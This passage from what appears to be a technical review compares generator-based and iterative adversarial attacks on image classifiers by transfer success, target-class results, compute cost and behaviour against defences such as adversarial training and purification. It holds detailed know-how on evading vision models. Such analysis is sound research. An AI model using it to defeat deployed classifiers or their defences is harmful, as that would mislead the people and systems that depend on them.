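The published average ranks LTP behind L2T and MEF, but on the seven unseen, undefended victims LTP is slightly ahead of both. L2T and MEF overtake it only because they do better against the defended models. Among the benchmark's attacks that use ResNet-50 as their only surrogate, only OPS and DRA (88.2%) beat LTP on these seven victims. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. Its lead over LTP is under one percentage point, and the benchmark doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so only OPS clearly beats LTP.

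LTP's success rate varies much more across architectures than that of OPS. It is between 98.4% and 99.8% on the three convolutional victims, but only 53.5% on ViT and 69.7% on PiT. On those two transformers, MEF reaches 68.4% and 80.8%, and OPS reaches 90.6% and 95.3%. LTP does beat MEF on Visformer and Swin, by about ten and six points. LTP is therefore as good a choice as an iterative attack against convolutional victims, but a recent iterative attack is better against a plain vision transformer.

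### What the benchmark can't settle

Whether an attack uses a generator does little to predict how well it transfers, because results vary widely among both generation-based and iterative attacks. Across the benchmark's seven generation-based attacks, averages on the seven unseen victims range from 40.8% for FAP to 87.5% for LTP. Iterative attacks vary even more, from 19.6% for I-FGSM to 96.5% for OPS.

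The category also includes DiffAttack, which averages 48.2% over all 13 models. DiffAttack changes each image by optimising its representation inside a pretrained diffusion model. Because it repeats this optimisation for every image, it isn't a perturbation generator, which is trained once and then run in a single pass. Including it makes generators as a group look slightly worse.

The surrogates may not match exactly either. dSVA, another attack in the category, trains its generator against the self-supervised transformers DINO and MAE, so its 68.0% on ResNet-50 is a transfer result. Nearly every iterative attack in the benchmark succeeds on more than 90% of images on its own surrogate, but ADA and GE-AdvGAN, two other generator methods, reach only 71.7% and 68.1% on ResNet-50, compared with about 90% on VGG-16. These two generators may be weak, or Wang and colleagues may have tested them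 on a network with different weights from those used in training.

Wang and colleagues themselves warn that comparisons between categories can mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. GE-AdvGAN, for example, trains its generator with a frequency transformation introduced in an iterative attack. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well attacks from different categories work together. This helps researchers who want to know whether a new loss or transformation is useful. But an attacker with one surrogate and one budget has to choose between complete attacks, and needs a comparison across categories to do that.

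Old baselines are a bigger problem than categories. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks do no better than VMI-FGSM, an earlier method that steadies the gradient by sampling points around the image. They also found that the papers introducing several input-transformation attacks compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. Papers on generators also use weak baselines. In 2019, a lead over MI-FGSM or DIM was good evidence that a generator transferred better than iterative attacks, but by 2026 many iterative attacks also beat DIM by 25 points or more.

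### Targeted attacks that run long enough

Iterative targeted attacks looked hopeless in the papers that introduced targeted generators. Part of the reason was that researchers stopped them too early. As Gu and colleagues recount, Zhao, Liu and Larson found that with enough steps, even I-FGSM combined with simple transfer techniques reached high targeted success. They improved it further by replacing cross-entropy with a logit loss:

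$$L = -Z_t(x')$$

Here $Z_t(x')$ is the surrogate's logit for the target class on the perturbed image. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, its gradient doesn't fade near the end of the attack.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the logit attack transfers better with more steps. Its test covers 1,000 images and the twelve surrogate-victim pairs formed by four convolutional networks. Average targeted success was 8.4% after 20 steps, 19.5% after 100 and 22.4% after 300. For the easiest pair, it rose from 31.4% to 71.8%. Even at 300 steps, four pairs stayed at 3% or below, so longer optimisation helps most where some transfer already exists.

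Most of TTP's original 66-point lead over DIM came from a baseline that was weaker than it needed to be. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* ran its baselines with their authors' default settings. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at a budget of 16, DIM reached the target class on 15.47% of images and TTP on 81.64%. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng and colleagues ran iterative attacks for 200 steps between the same two architectures, at the same budget, and combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. These attacks succeeded on 44.9% of images with cross-entropy and 70.0% with the logit loss. The two papers used different images and target classes, but the rise from 15% to 70% is too large for those differences alone to explain.

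The 2026 benchmark gave every iterative targeted attack 300 steps. The table again shows results on the seven unseen standard victim models separately from the published average over all 13 models.

| Attack | Kind | 7 unseen victims | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | iterative | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| OPS | iterative | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| AIM | generator | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| TTP | generator | 36.6% | 29.9% |
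| CFM | iterative | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| Everywhere | iterative | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| M3D | generator | 61.9% | 46.8% |
| L2T | iterative | 77.6% | 56.6% |

L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, is the only attack in the benchmark that beats M3D on the unseen victim models. OPS is by far the best untargeted attack but is among the weakest in this targeted comparison. A ranking of untargeted attacks is therefore a poor guide to which ones can make a model predict a chosen class.

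Two features of this test make its results hard to interpret. First, after 300 steps, the logit attack reaches the target on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, its own surrogate. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16 it succeeds on 22.8% of images, compared with 61.9% in *Everywhere Attack*. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet-50 weights, which were trained with heavier data augmentation and may be a harder surrogate for simple attacks. Second, each image in the dataset has its own target label. An iterative attack can aim at any label, but TTP and M3D need a trained generator for each one. Wang and colleagues leave such details to their code, so the generators may have been tested on fewer target labels than the iterative attacks.

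The success rate depends on which target classes are chosen. With the logit loss and the everywhere scheme, average success from ResNet-50 was 53.9% on TTP's ten target classes, 49.7% on randomly assigned classes and 36.1% when each image's target was the class the model ranked least likely.

### Attacking every region of the image

Zeng and colleagues designed the everywhere scheme as an addition to existing iterative attacks. They observed that classifiers rely on different parts of an image to recognise a given target class, so a perturbation that adds one target object may place it in a region the victim model doesn't use. At each step, their method divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random. For each of the nine, it makes a copy of the image that shows only that block, with the rest filled in with the average colour. It then pushes the nine copies and the full image towards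 the target class, so that many parts of the image come to carry target features independently.

They compared six iterative attacks, all with this addition, against ten generators released with TTP and one C-GSP generator they trained for the same ten classes. The surrogate was ResNet-50 and the perturbation budget was 16.

| Attack | Kind | Average | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
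|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM + everywhere | iterative | 75.5% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| TTP | generator | 59.8% | 75.4% | 79.5% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| SupHigh + everywhere | iterative | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.5% | 19.0% | 39.4% |
| Logit + everywhere | iterative | 53.9% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| C-GSP | generator | 47.3% | 57.0% | 67.5% | 30.1% | 34.4% |
| Cross-entropy + everywhere | iterative | 40.2% | 58.8% | 63.3% | 15.1% | 23.6% |

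Only one of the six iterative attacks, CFM, beats TTP on average, by nearly 16 points. CFM mixes features from other clean images into the surrogate's layers while it optimises, so it uses extra images, unlike a simple iterative attack, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The next best attack, SupHigh, which also suppresses the surrogate's other high-confidence labels, comes within two points of TTP on average. It does much better than TTP on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 but much worse on Inception-v3.

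The comparison leaves out M3D, a generator that was already available and beats TTP by 14 points in the M3D paper, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The comparison therefore shows that a strong iterative attack can outperform TTP, but not that it can outperform the best generator.

### Smaller budgets

Generators may need a large perturbation budget more than iterative attacks do. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* by comparing the generators TTP and C-GSP with iterative attacks improved by fine-tuning. Their method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), adjusts a finished adversarial image for a few more steps, strengthening features that support the target class and weakening those of the original class. These steps tend to circle around a good region of the loss, so the method averages the images along the way and gives later ones more weight.

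The table shows targeted success from ResNet-50, over TTP's ten target classes. The average is over Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, ε = 16 | DenseNet-121, ε = 8 | Average, ε = 16 | Average, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit + AaF | 78.8% | 44.8% | 59.1% | 30.6% |
| SupHigh + AaF | 80.5% | 48.3% | 60.9% | 33.0% |
| TTP | 79.5% | 38.6% | 64.9% | 29.5% |
| C-GSP | 67.5% | 8.3% | 51.5% | 6.3% |

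On DenseNet-121, TTP and the fine-tuned logit attack perform equally well at a perturbation budget of 16, but the iterative attack leads by about six points at a budget of 8. On average, TTP drops from first place at 16 to slightly behind all the iterative attacks at 8. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the generators' reliance on recognisable patterns of the target class, which are hard to draw within a small budget.

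C-GSP certainly depends on a large budget, since it keeps only an eighth of its success when the budget halves. The evidence that TTP does too is weaker. TTP keeps 45% of its average success, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned logit attack, and on Inception-v3 it still beats every iterative attack at both budgets. Its loss may also simply reflect its training budget. An iterative attack optimises for the budget it is given, whereas TTP's released generators were presumably trained at 16, the budget in its paper. If Zeng and colleagues only tightened the limit afterwards, they tested the generators at a budget they were not trained for. Retraining the generators at 8 would show how much of the loss comes from the approach itself.

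### Surrogates that favour one side

For targeted attacks, the comparisons above all use ResNet-50 as the source model, and iterative attacks transfer much better from it than from some other networks. In *Everywhere Attack*, the best iterative combination, CFM with the everywhere scheme, averages 69.8% success from ResNet-50 and 61.4% from DenseNet-121 on random targets, but only 26.1% from VGG-16 and 26.8% from Inception-v3.

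Generators' success rates drop much less than those of iterative attacks when the surrogate is weaker. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the iterative attack CFM with the everywhere scheme succeeds on 39.5% of images. From VGG-19 to the same victim, the generators TTP and M3D reach 46% and 79%. From Inception-v3, the conditional generator C-GSP averages 51.1% on six unseen classifiers, and Dual-Flow averages 74.0%. These figures come from different papers with different victims and target classes, and no one has run the methods side by side. But the target classes probably explain little of the 40-point gap between M3D and CFM, because random targets were only about four points harder than TTP's ten classes in the test of the logit attack. A generator's advantage in targeted attacks is probably largest when the attacker only has a surrogate that transfers poorly.

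An iterative attacker can also change surrogates without training anything. When Zeng and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a version given light adversarial training, the average success of the plain logit attack on ordinary victim models rose from 38.6% to 46.0%. An attacker who uses a generator would have to train a new generator to benefit from a better surrogate.

### What each kind of attack costs

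Most comparisons give every iterative attack the same number of steps. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, argue that this doesn't match an attacker's goal of achieving the highest success within a given time. When they compared transfer attacks by running time, some could run for more iterations and succeed more often. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks improve transfer by evaluating gradients on many copies of the image, which takes more computation, and they ask future papers to report how much. Their own tables list only success rates, so they don't show how much computation OPS used to outperform LTP.

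A generator has a large fixed cost and a small cost per image. If training costs $F$, the generator costs $c_g$ per image and the iterative attack costs $c_i$, the two break even after

$$n = \frac{F}{c_i - c_g}$$

images. Training one TTP generator takes about 2 million passes forward and back through the surrogate. A 300-step iterative attack needs 300 such passes per image. Counting only the passes through the surrogate, TTP breaks even at about 6,700 images, all aimed at the same target class.

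More elaborate iterative attacks lower this number:

| Iterative attack | Surrogate passes per image | TTP breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, one image per step | 300 | about 6,700 images |
| 300 steps, two images per step | 600 | about 3,300 images |
| Everywhere, 200 steps, ten images per step | 2,000 | 1,000 images |

The second row matches the attack in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which processes the whole image and a random crop at each step. According to that paper, several competing methods need at least five forward passes per step.

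These counts leave out the computation needed to run the generator during training. One pass of a 224-by-224 image through the standard generator takes about 27 billion multiplications, counted layer by layer, because its six residual blocks process 256 channels at a fairly high resolution. A pass through the ResNet-50 surrogate takes about 4 billion. Each training image therefore requires about seven and a half times as much computation as a pass through the surrogate alone, and the break-even point for the 300-step attack rises from 6,700 images to about 50,000. With a heavier surrogate such as VGG-19, which takes nearly 20 billion multiplications, it would be about 16,000.

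A generator's single pass saves less than 80% of the computation needed for a ten-step attack on ResNet-50. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the ten-step attack takes about as much as 30 forward passes, or some 120 billion multiplications. The saving is larger against a 300-step targeted attack, where the generator uses less than a hundredth of the computation per image.

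The number of target classes matters as much as the number of images. To perturb 1,000 images, each towards a different class, a 300-step attack needs 300,000 surrogate passes. TTP would need 1,000 generators, one per class, and 2 billion passes. A conditional generator such as CD-MTA, trained on about 3.25 million image pairs, spreads its training over all the classes. Again counting only surrogate passes, it breaks even with the 300-step attack at about 11,000 images, whatever their target classes. But it reaches the target class much less often when it wasn't trained on that class.

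Zeng and colleagues concede that a trained generator makes adversarial images far more efficiently than any iterative attack. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* reports 2.3 seconds for its attack, presumably per image. At that speed, perturbing the 49,950 images that Naseer and colleagues used to test each target class would take about 32 hours. An ordinary generator, timed at 3 milliseconds per image in the experiments on AIM, would take two and a half minutes. The hardware may differ, but not enough to close that gap. For a few hundred images, an iterative attack takes less computation overall and needs no training data. An attacker who has to alter images as they arrive, such as frames of a video, can't wait two seconds for each one and would need a generator even if it transferred slightly less well.

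## Why might a trained generator transfer better?

A trained generator fools unseen networks far more often than I-FGSM and MI-FGSM do, even with a similar class-score loss, so something about training other than the loss must help. Training on thousands of images probably rules out perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network near one image, and it seems to push the generator towards a single texture that works on almost any photograph. The evidence for both ideas is indirect. Class-like shapes matter in targeted attacks, but iterative attacks can produce them too. Smoothness explains little of the transfer to undefended networks. A better loss improves transfer a great deal, but it also does so for iterative attacks.

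### Overfitting to one image and one surrogate

An iterative attack adjusts more than 100,000 pixel values until one network misclassifies one image. Different networks have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small exceptional regions of its own, which Dong and colleagues call holes. With so many values to adjust, the attack easily gets stuck in a hole and can settle on a pattern that works only because of that hole.

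The effect of the number of steps fits this account. Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM against Inception-v3 with one step (equivalent to FGSM) to ten, dividing a budget of 16 equally among them. Going from one step to ten made the attack stronger on Inception-v3 but lowered its success on ResNet-152 from 25.3% to 16.2%. MI-FGSM didn't lose transfer in this way. Its successive updates also pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's, which may be how momentum carries it past the holes.

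Stronger evidence comes from adding surrogates. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data, so an attack on several surrogates should overfit less. They tested this on four undefended networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152), with ten steps for both iterative attacks. These are average success rates on networks that the attack didn't use:

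| Attack | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| I-FGSM | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 78.8% |

I-FGSM transfers worse than the cruder one-step attack with one surrogate, but much better with three. This is what one would expect if I-FGSM, which fits its surrogates more closely, overfits when it has only one.

It is less clear that this explains the success of generators, because a CDA or LTP generator trains on more images but still against only one surrogate. To memorise a separate perturbation for each of 80,000 paintings, a generator would have to store about 12 billion pixel changes in 7.8 million weights. It could in principle compute a perturbation specific to each image instead, but it is more likely to learn something that works on many images. It then couldn't rely on quirks that the surrogate has near only one image, though it could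 still exploit quirks that the surrogate has everywhere.

Generators do overfit to the surrogate in that broader sense. The CDA generators trained against VGG-16 fooled it on nearly every image but ResNet-152 on only about half. M3D's bound doesn't help explain a generator's advantage either, since it applies to perturbed images however the attacker made them.

More optimisation can also improve transfer. Targeted iterative attacks transfer better when run for hundreds of steps, and Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that optimisers that converge faster tend to produce more transferable perturbations. If fitting the surrogate too closely were the only obstacle to transfer, faster convergence should make transfer worse.

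An attacker can also reduce overfitting while optimising each image separately. Across twelve surrogate-victim pairs, the averaging method of Zeng and colleagues reached 24.6% targeted success on images first made with cross-entropy, compared with 19.6% for fine-tuning that keeps only the last image. On images first made with the logit loss, the rates were 30.4% and 27.7%. Part of the gain may come from two other changes, because they also masked whole patches instead of single pixels and smoothed the feature weights. Still, the overfitting seems to come from plain iterative attacks rather than from per-image optimisation in general. OPS, the strongest recent iterative attack, transfers better than any generator in the benchmark.

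### One texture for almost any image

A generator can produce a different perturbation for every image, but it often produces nearly the same one. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi show that LTP and BIA produce almost the same circular texture whatever the input. The texture seems to come from the few channels that an LTP generator disturbs in the attacked layer of VGG-16. They synthesised images that strongly activate the eight most disturbed channels, and those images resembled one another and the texture in the perturbed photographs.

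Another method arrived at a fixed pattern without a generator. Gu and colleagues describe regionally homogeneous perturbations (RHP), which pass the surrogate's gradient through a small trained transformation $T$ before a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(T(\nabla_x J(x,y))\big)$$

In RHP, fitting $T$ on many images made its output converge to the same perturbation for every image, although the objective doesn't require this. A near-universal pattern may be the easiest solution when one set of weights has to work for many images.

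A fixed pattern can fool a network on any photograph only if the network responds to the pattern much as it would to a real texture, and more strongly than it responds to the photograph. Suppose the pattern raises the logit for "coral" by 9 on every image. A dog photograph with logits of 9 for "dog" and 2 for "coral" is then classified as coral, at 11. A bus photograph with 10 for "bus" and 3 for "coral" is also classified as coral, at 12. The pattern acts as a feature, so it can fool other networks that have learned to detect that feature.

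A researcher could easily test this account. If it is right, the logits for a perturbed image should resemble the logits for the pattern alone more than those for the clean photograph, and photographs of very different things should receive the same few labels.

Existing comparisons with universal perturbations give mixed support to the idea that adapting to each image improves transfer. The fixed patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues transferred better than the CDA generators from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, but far worse from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. Adapting to the image therefore isn't necessary for good transfer from VGG-16, but it may be from ResNet-152. The evidence isn't conclusive, because CDA also uses a different loss and algorithm from the fixed patterns.

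Relying on one texture also has a cost, which is why Nakka and Alahi treat it as a weakness. If a victim doesn't respond to that texture, the attack fails on most images at once. Their results for two generators trained against VGG-16, at a budget of 10, show how uneven this can be:

| Victim | GAP | LTP |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | 80.2% | 94.3% |
| HRNet | 66.1% | 93.8% |
| AlexNet | 50.7% | 42.2% |
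| PNASNet | 57.3% | 33.8% |

LTP is the better attack on average, but on PNASNet it does more than 23 points worse than GAP's older class-score loss. Of NAT's 40 single-channel generators, one was the most effective against 23 of the 41 victim models, and the best generator for the other 18 varied. Evidently, a pattern can work on nearly every image without working on every network.

### Shapes of the target class

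Targeted perturbations often contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as the blades of a snowmobile. This could explain why they transfer, because any network that classifies snowmobiles correctly has to respond to how snowmobiles look. If so, other networks should recognise the target in the perturbation even when it isn't added to a photograph.

A generator's perturbations may transfer better when other models can recognise the target class in them. Given the perturbations without the images, DenseNet-121 assigned more of M3D's than of TTP's to the target class, and more of Dual-Flow's than of CGNC's. In each pair, the attack with the more recognisable perturbations also transferred better. But two comparisons are weak evidence, and a stronger attack might score higher on both tests for some other reason.

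Zeng and colleagues also blame the generators' losses at small budgets on the generators' reliance on such shapes, but the results for individual victims only partly support this. For each attack, the table shows how much of the success at a budget of 16 remains at a budget of 8, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The iterative attack uses the logit loss and Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuning method.

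| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned logit attack (iterative) | 12% | 57% | 59% |
| TTP (generator) | 14% | 49% | 59% |
| C-GSP (conditional generator) | 1% | 12% | 18% |

TTP loses more than the iterative attack only on DenseNet-121. C-GSP loses far more on all three victim models, but it also differs from TTP in using one network for ten target classes and in enforcing the budget with a tanh. If TTP relies on class-like shapes, either these shapes keep their effect at a budget of 8 about as well as the iterative attack's patterns do, or the iterative attack produces them too.

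The second possibility is plausible. The everywhere scheme improves iterative attacks, which work on one image at a time, by making many regions of the image carry features of the target. Class-like shapes are therefore a good explanation of targeted transfer in general, but they explain a generator's advantage less well. That advantage may come from variety in the source images. A generator has to turn images of dogs, buses and teapots into the same target, such as a snowmobile, so it can't rely on one photograph's chance resemblance to that target. Class-like shapes also explain little about untargeted attacks, whose textures needn't resemble any class.

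### Smoothness and size

A convolutional generator computes most of its perturbation at a quarter of the image's resolution and then enlarges it, so neighbouring pixels tend to change in related ways. An iterative attack sets each pixel from its own gradient, and the values can alternate from one pixel to the next. Such fine patterns may depend on details of the surrogate's first layers, while broader ones may affect many networks. Gu and colleagues write that researchers believe generative models have several benefits, including smoother perturbations. Their explanation is that the search takes place in a compact latent space instead of among individual pixels, but they cite no test of whether this improves transfer.

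If smoothness were the main cause, smoothing an iterative attack should close much of the gap. The translation-invariant method (TIM) does roughly this by blurring the gradient before each step. The blurring takes little computation and approximates a search for a perturbation that works on slightly shifted copies of an image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding TIM to MI-FGSM left success on VGG-16 unchanged at 57.9% and lowered it on the transformer Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. Average success over the seven unseen, undefended victims fell from 34.3% to 31.1%. TIM helped mainly against some of the defended models. In the 2019 comparison with CDA, blurring added only about one point to DIM.

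However, Naseer and colleagues improved the transfer of TTP's generator by applying a 3×3 blur to its output. This is some evidence against the idea that a convolutional generator is already smooth enough. If the architecture alone produced broad patterns, the extra blur should change little.

Transfer may depend more on how much of the budget a perturbation uses than on how smooth it is. Dong and colleagues mention that momentum increases a perturbation's Euclidean length, and that this may help it transfer. With a limit of 16 per pixel value, I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 moves a value only 3.2 from its original if six steps go up and four go down. A generator whose raw output exceeds the limit at that pixel moves it by the full 16. In comparisons at equal budgets, some of the benefit attributed to training may therefore come from simply making larger changes.

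### How much the loss explains

The relativistic loss explains only a small part of CDA's lead over simple iterative attacks. It added seven to nine points over plain cross-entropy, while CDA leads MI-FGSM by 42 points on the benchmark's seven unseen victim models. The two figures come from experiments with different surrogates and budgets, but they differ so much that something other than the loss probably accounts for much of the lead.

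For targeted attacks, the choice of loss explains much more of the generator's advantage. When Zeng and colleagues switched an iterative attack from cross-entropy to the logit loss, its transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 improved by enough to close most of the 29-point gap with a CDA generator, although the generator's target classes and images were different. The fading gradient of cross-entropy may hurt an iterative attack more than a generator. While a generator trains, images not yet classified as the target keep changing the shared weights, which can also strengthen the perturbations of other images.

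Intermediate features offer a second comparison, between LTP and the intermediate level attack (ILA). *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* presents ILA as a remedy for overfitting to the source model. ILA takes a finished adversarial image $x'$ and looks for a new one, $x''$, that pushes the features of layer $l$ further in the same direction. In the simpler of its two versions, it minimises

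$$L_{\mathrm{ILA}} = -\big(f_l(x')-f_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_l(x'')-f_l(x)\big)$$

LTP instead maximises the squared distance between clean and perturbed features, regardless of direction. Suppose the first attack moved two features by (1, 2). Under ILA, a new shift of (2, 4) scores 10 and a shift of (5, 0) scores 5, so the first ranks higher. Under LTP's loss they score 20 and 25, so the second ranks higher. A shift of (−2, −4) scores −10 under ILA but 20 under LTP, the same as (2, 4).

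ILA therefore takes its direction from an attack that may already have overfitted. But LTP's loss can't simply replace ILA's in an iterative attack that starts from the clean image. The squared distance and its gradient are both zero there, so the attack would never move without a random start.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes both methods and stronger iterative attacks on features. All use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The table shows average success on the seven unseen, undefended victim models.

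| Attack | Kind | What it attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | iterative | class scores | 34.3% |
| ILA | iterative | features, in a direction already found | about 38% |
| FIA | iterative | features weighted by importance | 39.4% |
| P2FA | iterative | important features, then the pixels that produce them | 79.6% |
| BFA | iterative | features that help and hurt the prediction, separately | 80.7% |
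| CDA | generator | class scores | 76.7% |
| LTP | generator | features | 87.5% |

LTP beats ILA by nearly 50 points but BFA by only about seven, so the ILA comparison alone overstates the support for training a generator. Iterative attacks on features range from about 38% to 81% depending on how they use the features, a spread nearly as large as LTP's lead over ILA. Attacking features instead of class scores adds about 11 points for generators and anywhere from about 4 to 46 for iterative attacks.

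ILA also improved transfer in the targeted tests by Zeng and colleagues. It raised average success over twelve surrogate-victim pairs from 9.8% to 17.0% for images first made with cross-entropy, and from 21.7% to 26.3% for the logit loss, using 170 steps in total instead of 200. A feature loss therefore improves transfer without a trained generator, but these results don't show how well each kind of attack would transfer with the same loss.

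### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these comparisons changes only whether the attacker learns the perturbation or optimises it. LTP and ILA differ in loss, starting point and number of images as well. A cleaner experiment would fix the surrogate (one ResNet-50 with one set of weights), the layer, LTP's squared-distance loss, the budget, the projection and the 1,000 test images. It would then make the perturbations in four ways:

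1. Train a generator on ImageNet and run it on the test images.
2. Optimise the pixels of each test image separately, from a small random start, for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.
3. Optimise one fixed pattern on the generator's training images and add it to every test image.
4. Fit a new, untrained generator to each test image separately.

The fourth method keeps the generator's architecture but removes the training on many images, so it separates smoothness from overfitting. Each explanation then predicts a different result on unseen victims:

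| If the main cause is | then on unseen victims |
|---|---|
| overfitting | the trained generator beats both per-image methods, by more as the steps increase |
| a near-universal pattern | the fixed pattern does about as well as the trained generator |
| smoothness | the generator fitted to one image does about as well as the trained one, and both beat pixel optimisation |
| the loss | pixel optimisation does about as well as the trained generator |

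More than one cause could operate at once, so the size of each gap would matter more than which method ranked first. The researcher should also report the perturbations' Euclidean length and the loss they reach on the surrogate, because a method could transfer better only because it uses more of the budget or optimises more thoroughly.

A targeted version could test the class-shape explanation. It would use the same target-class loss for all four methods, train separate generators at budgets of 8 and 16, and feed the perturbations alone to other networks. If class shapes give generators their advantage, other networks should classify the generators' perturbations as the target class more often than the optimised ones, and the advantage should shrink at the smaller budget even with a generator trained for it.

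The pixel optimisation would take a million passes through the surrogate (1,000 steps on each of 1,000 images), fewer than the 1.2 million that LTP needs for its single epoch on ImageNet. The test should run at least twice, once with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and once with VGG-16, because the comparison between CDA and universal perturbations gave opposite results for a ResNet and a VGG.

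## How do generators fare against robust models and purifying defences?

Generators trained against ordinary classifiers have little effect on a classifier trained to resist attacks on itself. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, CDA and LTP probably raise such a model's error by only three or four percentage points, and M3D, the best targeted generator, reaches its target class on 0.2% of images. Some other defences fail badly. For example, LTP misleads a classifier protected by the denoiser HGD on 97.3% of images. CDA did defeat adversarially trained models in a 2019 test, but those models had been trained with a weaker method.

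### How the defences work

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. Ensemble adversarial training generates many of these examples from other, pretrained networks, using a single gradient step as in FGSM. This takes little compute, but those examples don't depend on the classifier's weights. Multi-step adversarial training runs an iterative attack against the classifier itself throughout training, so the examples get harder as the classifier improves. Fast adversarial training, which produced the robust model in the benchmark, approximates this with one step from a random starting point, still against the classifier itself.

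Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. It comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class appears with probability $p$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of an image by 16/255 has a length of 24.3, about twenty times as much. Whatever protection smoothing offers against a generator at the usual budget, it doesn't come from the guarantee.

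Purification cleans the image before classification, without changing the classifier. HGD is a denoising network trained to make the classifier's high-level features for the cleaned image match those for the unperturbed original. NRP is trained without labels to remove perturbations designed to distort a network's features. DiffPure adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

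### CDA against ensemble-trained classifiers

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues tested CDA on three ensemble-trained classifiers: two versions of Inception-v3 (ens3 and ens4) and one Inception-ResNet-v2. All the attacks below used an ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16. "Blurred" means they smoothed the generator's raw output with a small Gaussian filter before projecting it into the budget.

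| Attack | Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3 (ens4) | Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 24.2% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 20.5% |
| TI-DIM | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% | 43.8% |
| CDA, trained on comics | 39.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% | 36.5% |
| CDA, trained on ImageNet | 55.4% | 60.5% | 36.4% | 50.8% |
| CDA, trained on paintings | 69.3% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 69.6% |
| CDA, trained on ImageNet, blurred | 78.6% | 78.4% | 68.9% | 75.3% |
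| CDA, trained on paintings, blurred | 85.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 81.7% |

The 86.5% "absolute" gain over TI-DIM that the paper reports is relative, as it was for the undefended victims. The blurred paintings generator leads by 37.9 percentage points.

The blur doesn't explain CDA's lead, since TI-DIM also uses one (on the gradient). Without blur in either method, the paintings generator leads DIM by 49 points. The choice of surrogate matters more. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as its surrogate, TI-DIM averages 60.3% on the same three victims, which would cut CDA's lead to 21 points.

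The training images also matter far more here than on ordinary victims, where generators trained on paintings, comics and ImageNet photographs all averaged between 98% and 100%. Against the ensemble-trained models, the paintings generator beats the comics generator by 33 points before blurring. Perhaps a generator learns broader patterns from broad brushwork than from the sharp lines of a comic, although the paper doesn't test this. The table leaves out the blurred comics generator because its three published figures (60.3%, 58.8% and 42.8%) match those for TI-DIM with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, which looks like a copying error.

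Naseer and colleagues also measured how much each attack raised error above the clean rate on 5,000 ImageNet images. At a budget of 16, the blurred paintings generator raised the three models' error by 46.3 points on average. RHP, the near-universal pattern built from transformed gradients, raised it by 29.6 points with the same surrogate. GAP, which is also a trained generator, raised it by only 4.5 points, so trained generators aren't always strong against these models.

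The two tests also gave different results for the same attack. On the 5,000-image set, at a budget of 32, the blurred generator raised the error of Inception-v3 (ens3) by 73.1 points, so the model's error on clean images can be at most 26.9%. At a budget of 16 the attack added 47.8 points, so the total error was at most 74.7%, compared with 85.2% on the 1,000-image set. The smaller set seems to be easier to attack, and the headline rates may be too high for ordinary ImageNet images.

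### Why longer training backfired

With longer training, CDA's generators transferred better to ordinary models but worse to ensemble-trained ones. Naseer and colleagues observed this with one generator, trained on paintings against Inception-v3, when they tested it on an ordinary and an ensemble-trained version of Inception-ResNet-v2. They therefore trained for ten epochs when attacking ordinary models and stopped early when attacking adversarially trained ones.

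Over the same period, the generator's patterns changed from smooth after one epoch to strong and local by the tenth, when they had settled. Naseer and colleagues argue that a generator trained only against an ordinary network ends up producing the kind of perturbation that adversarially trained models were trained on.

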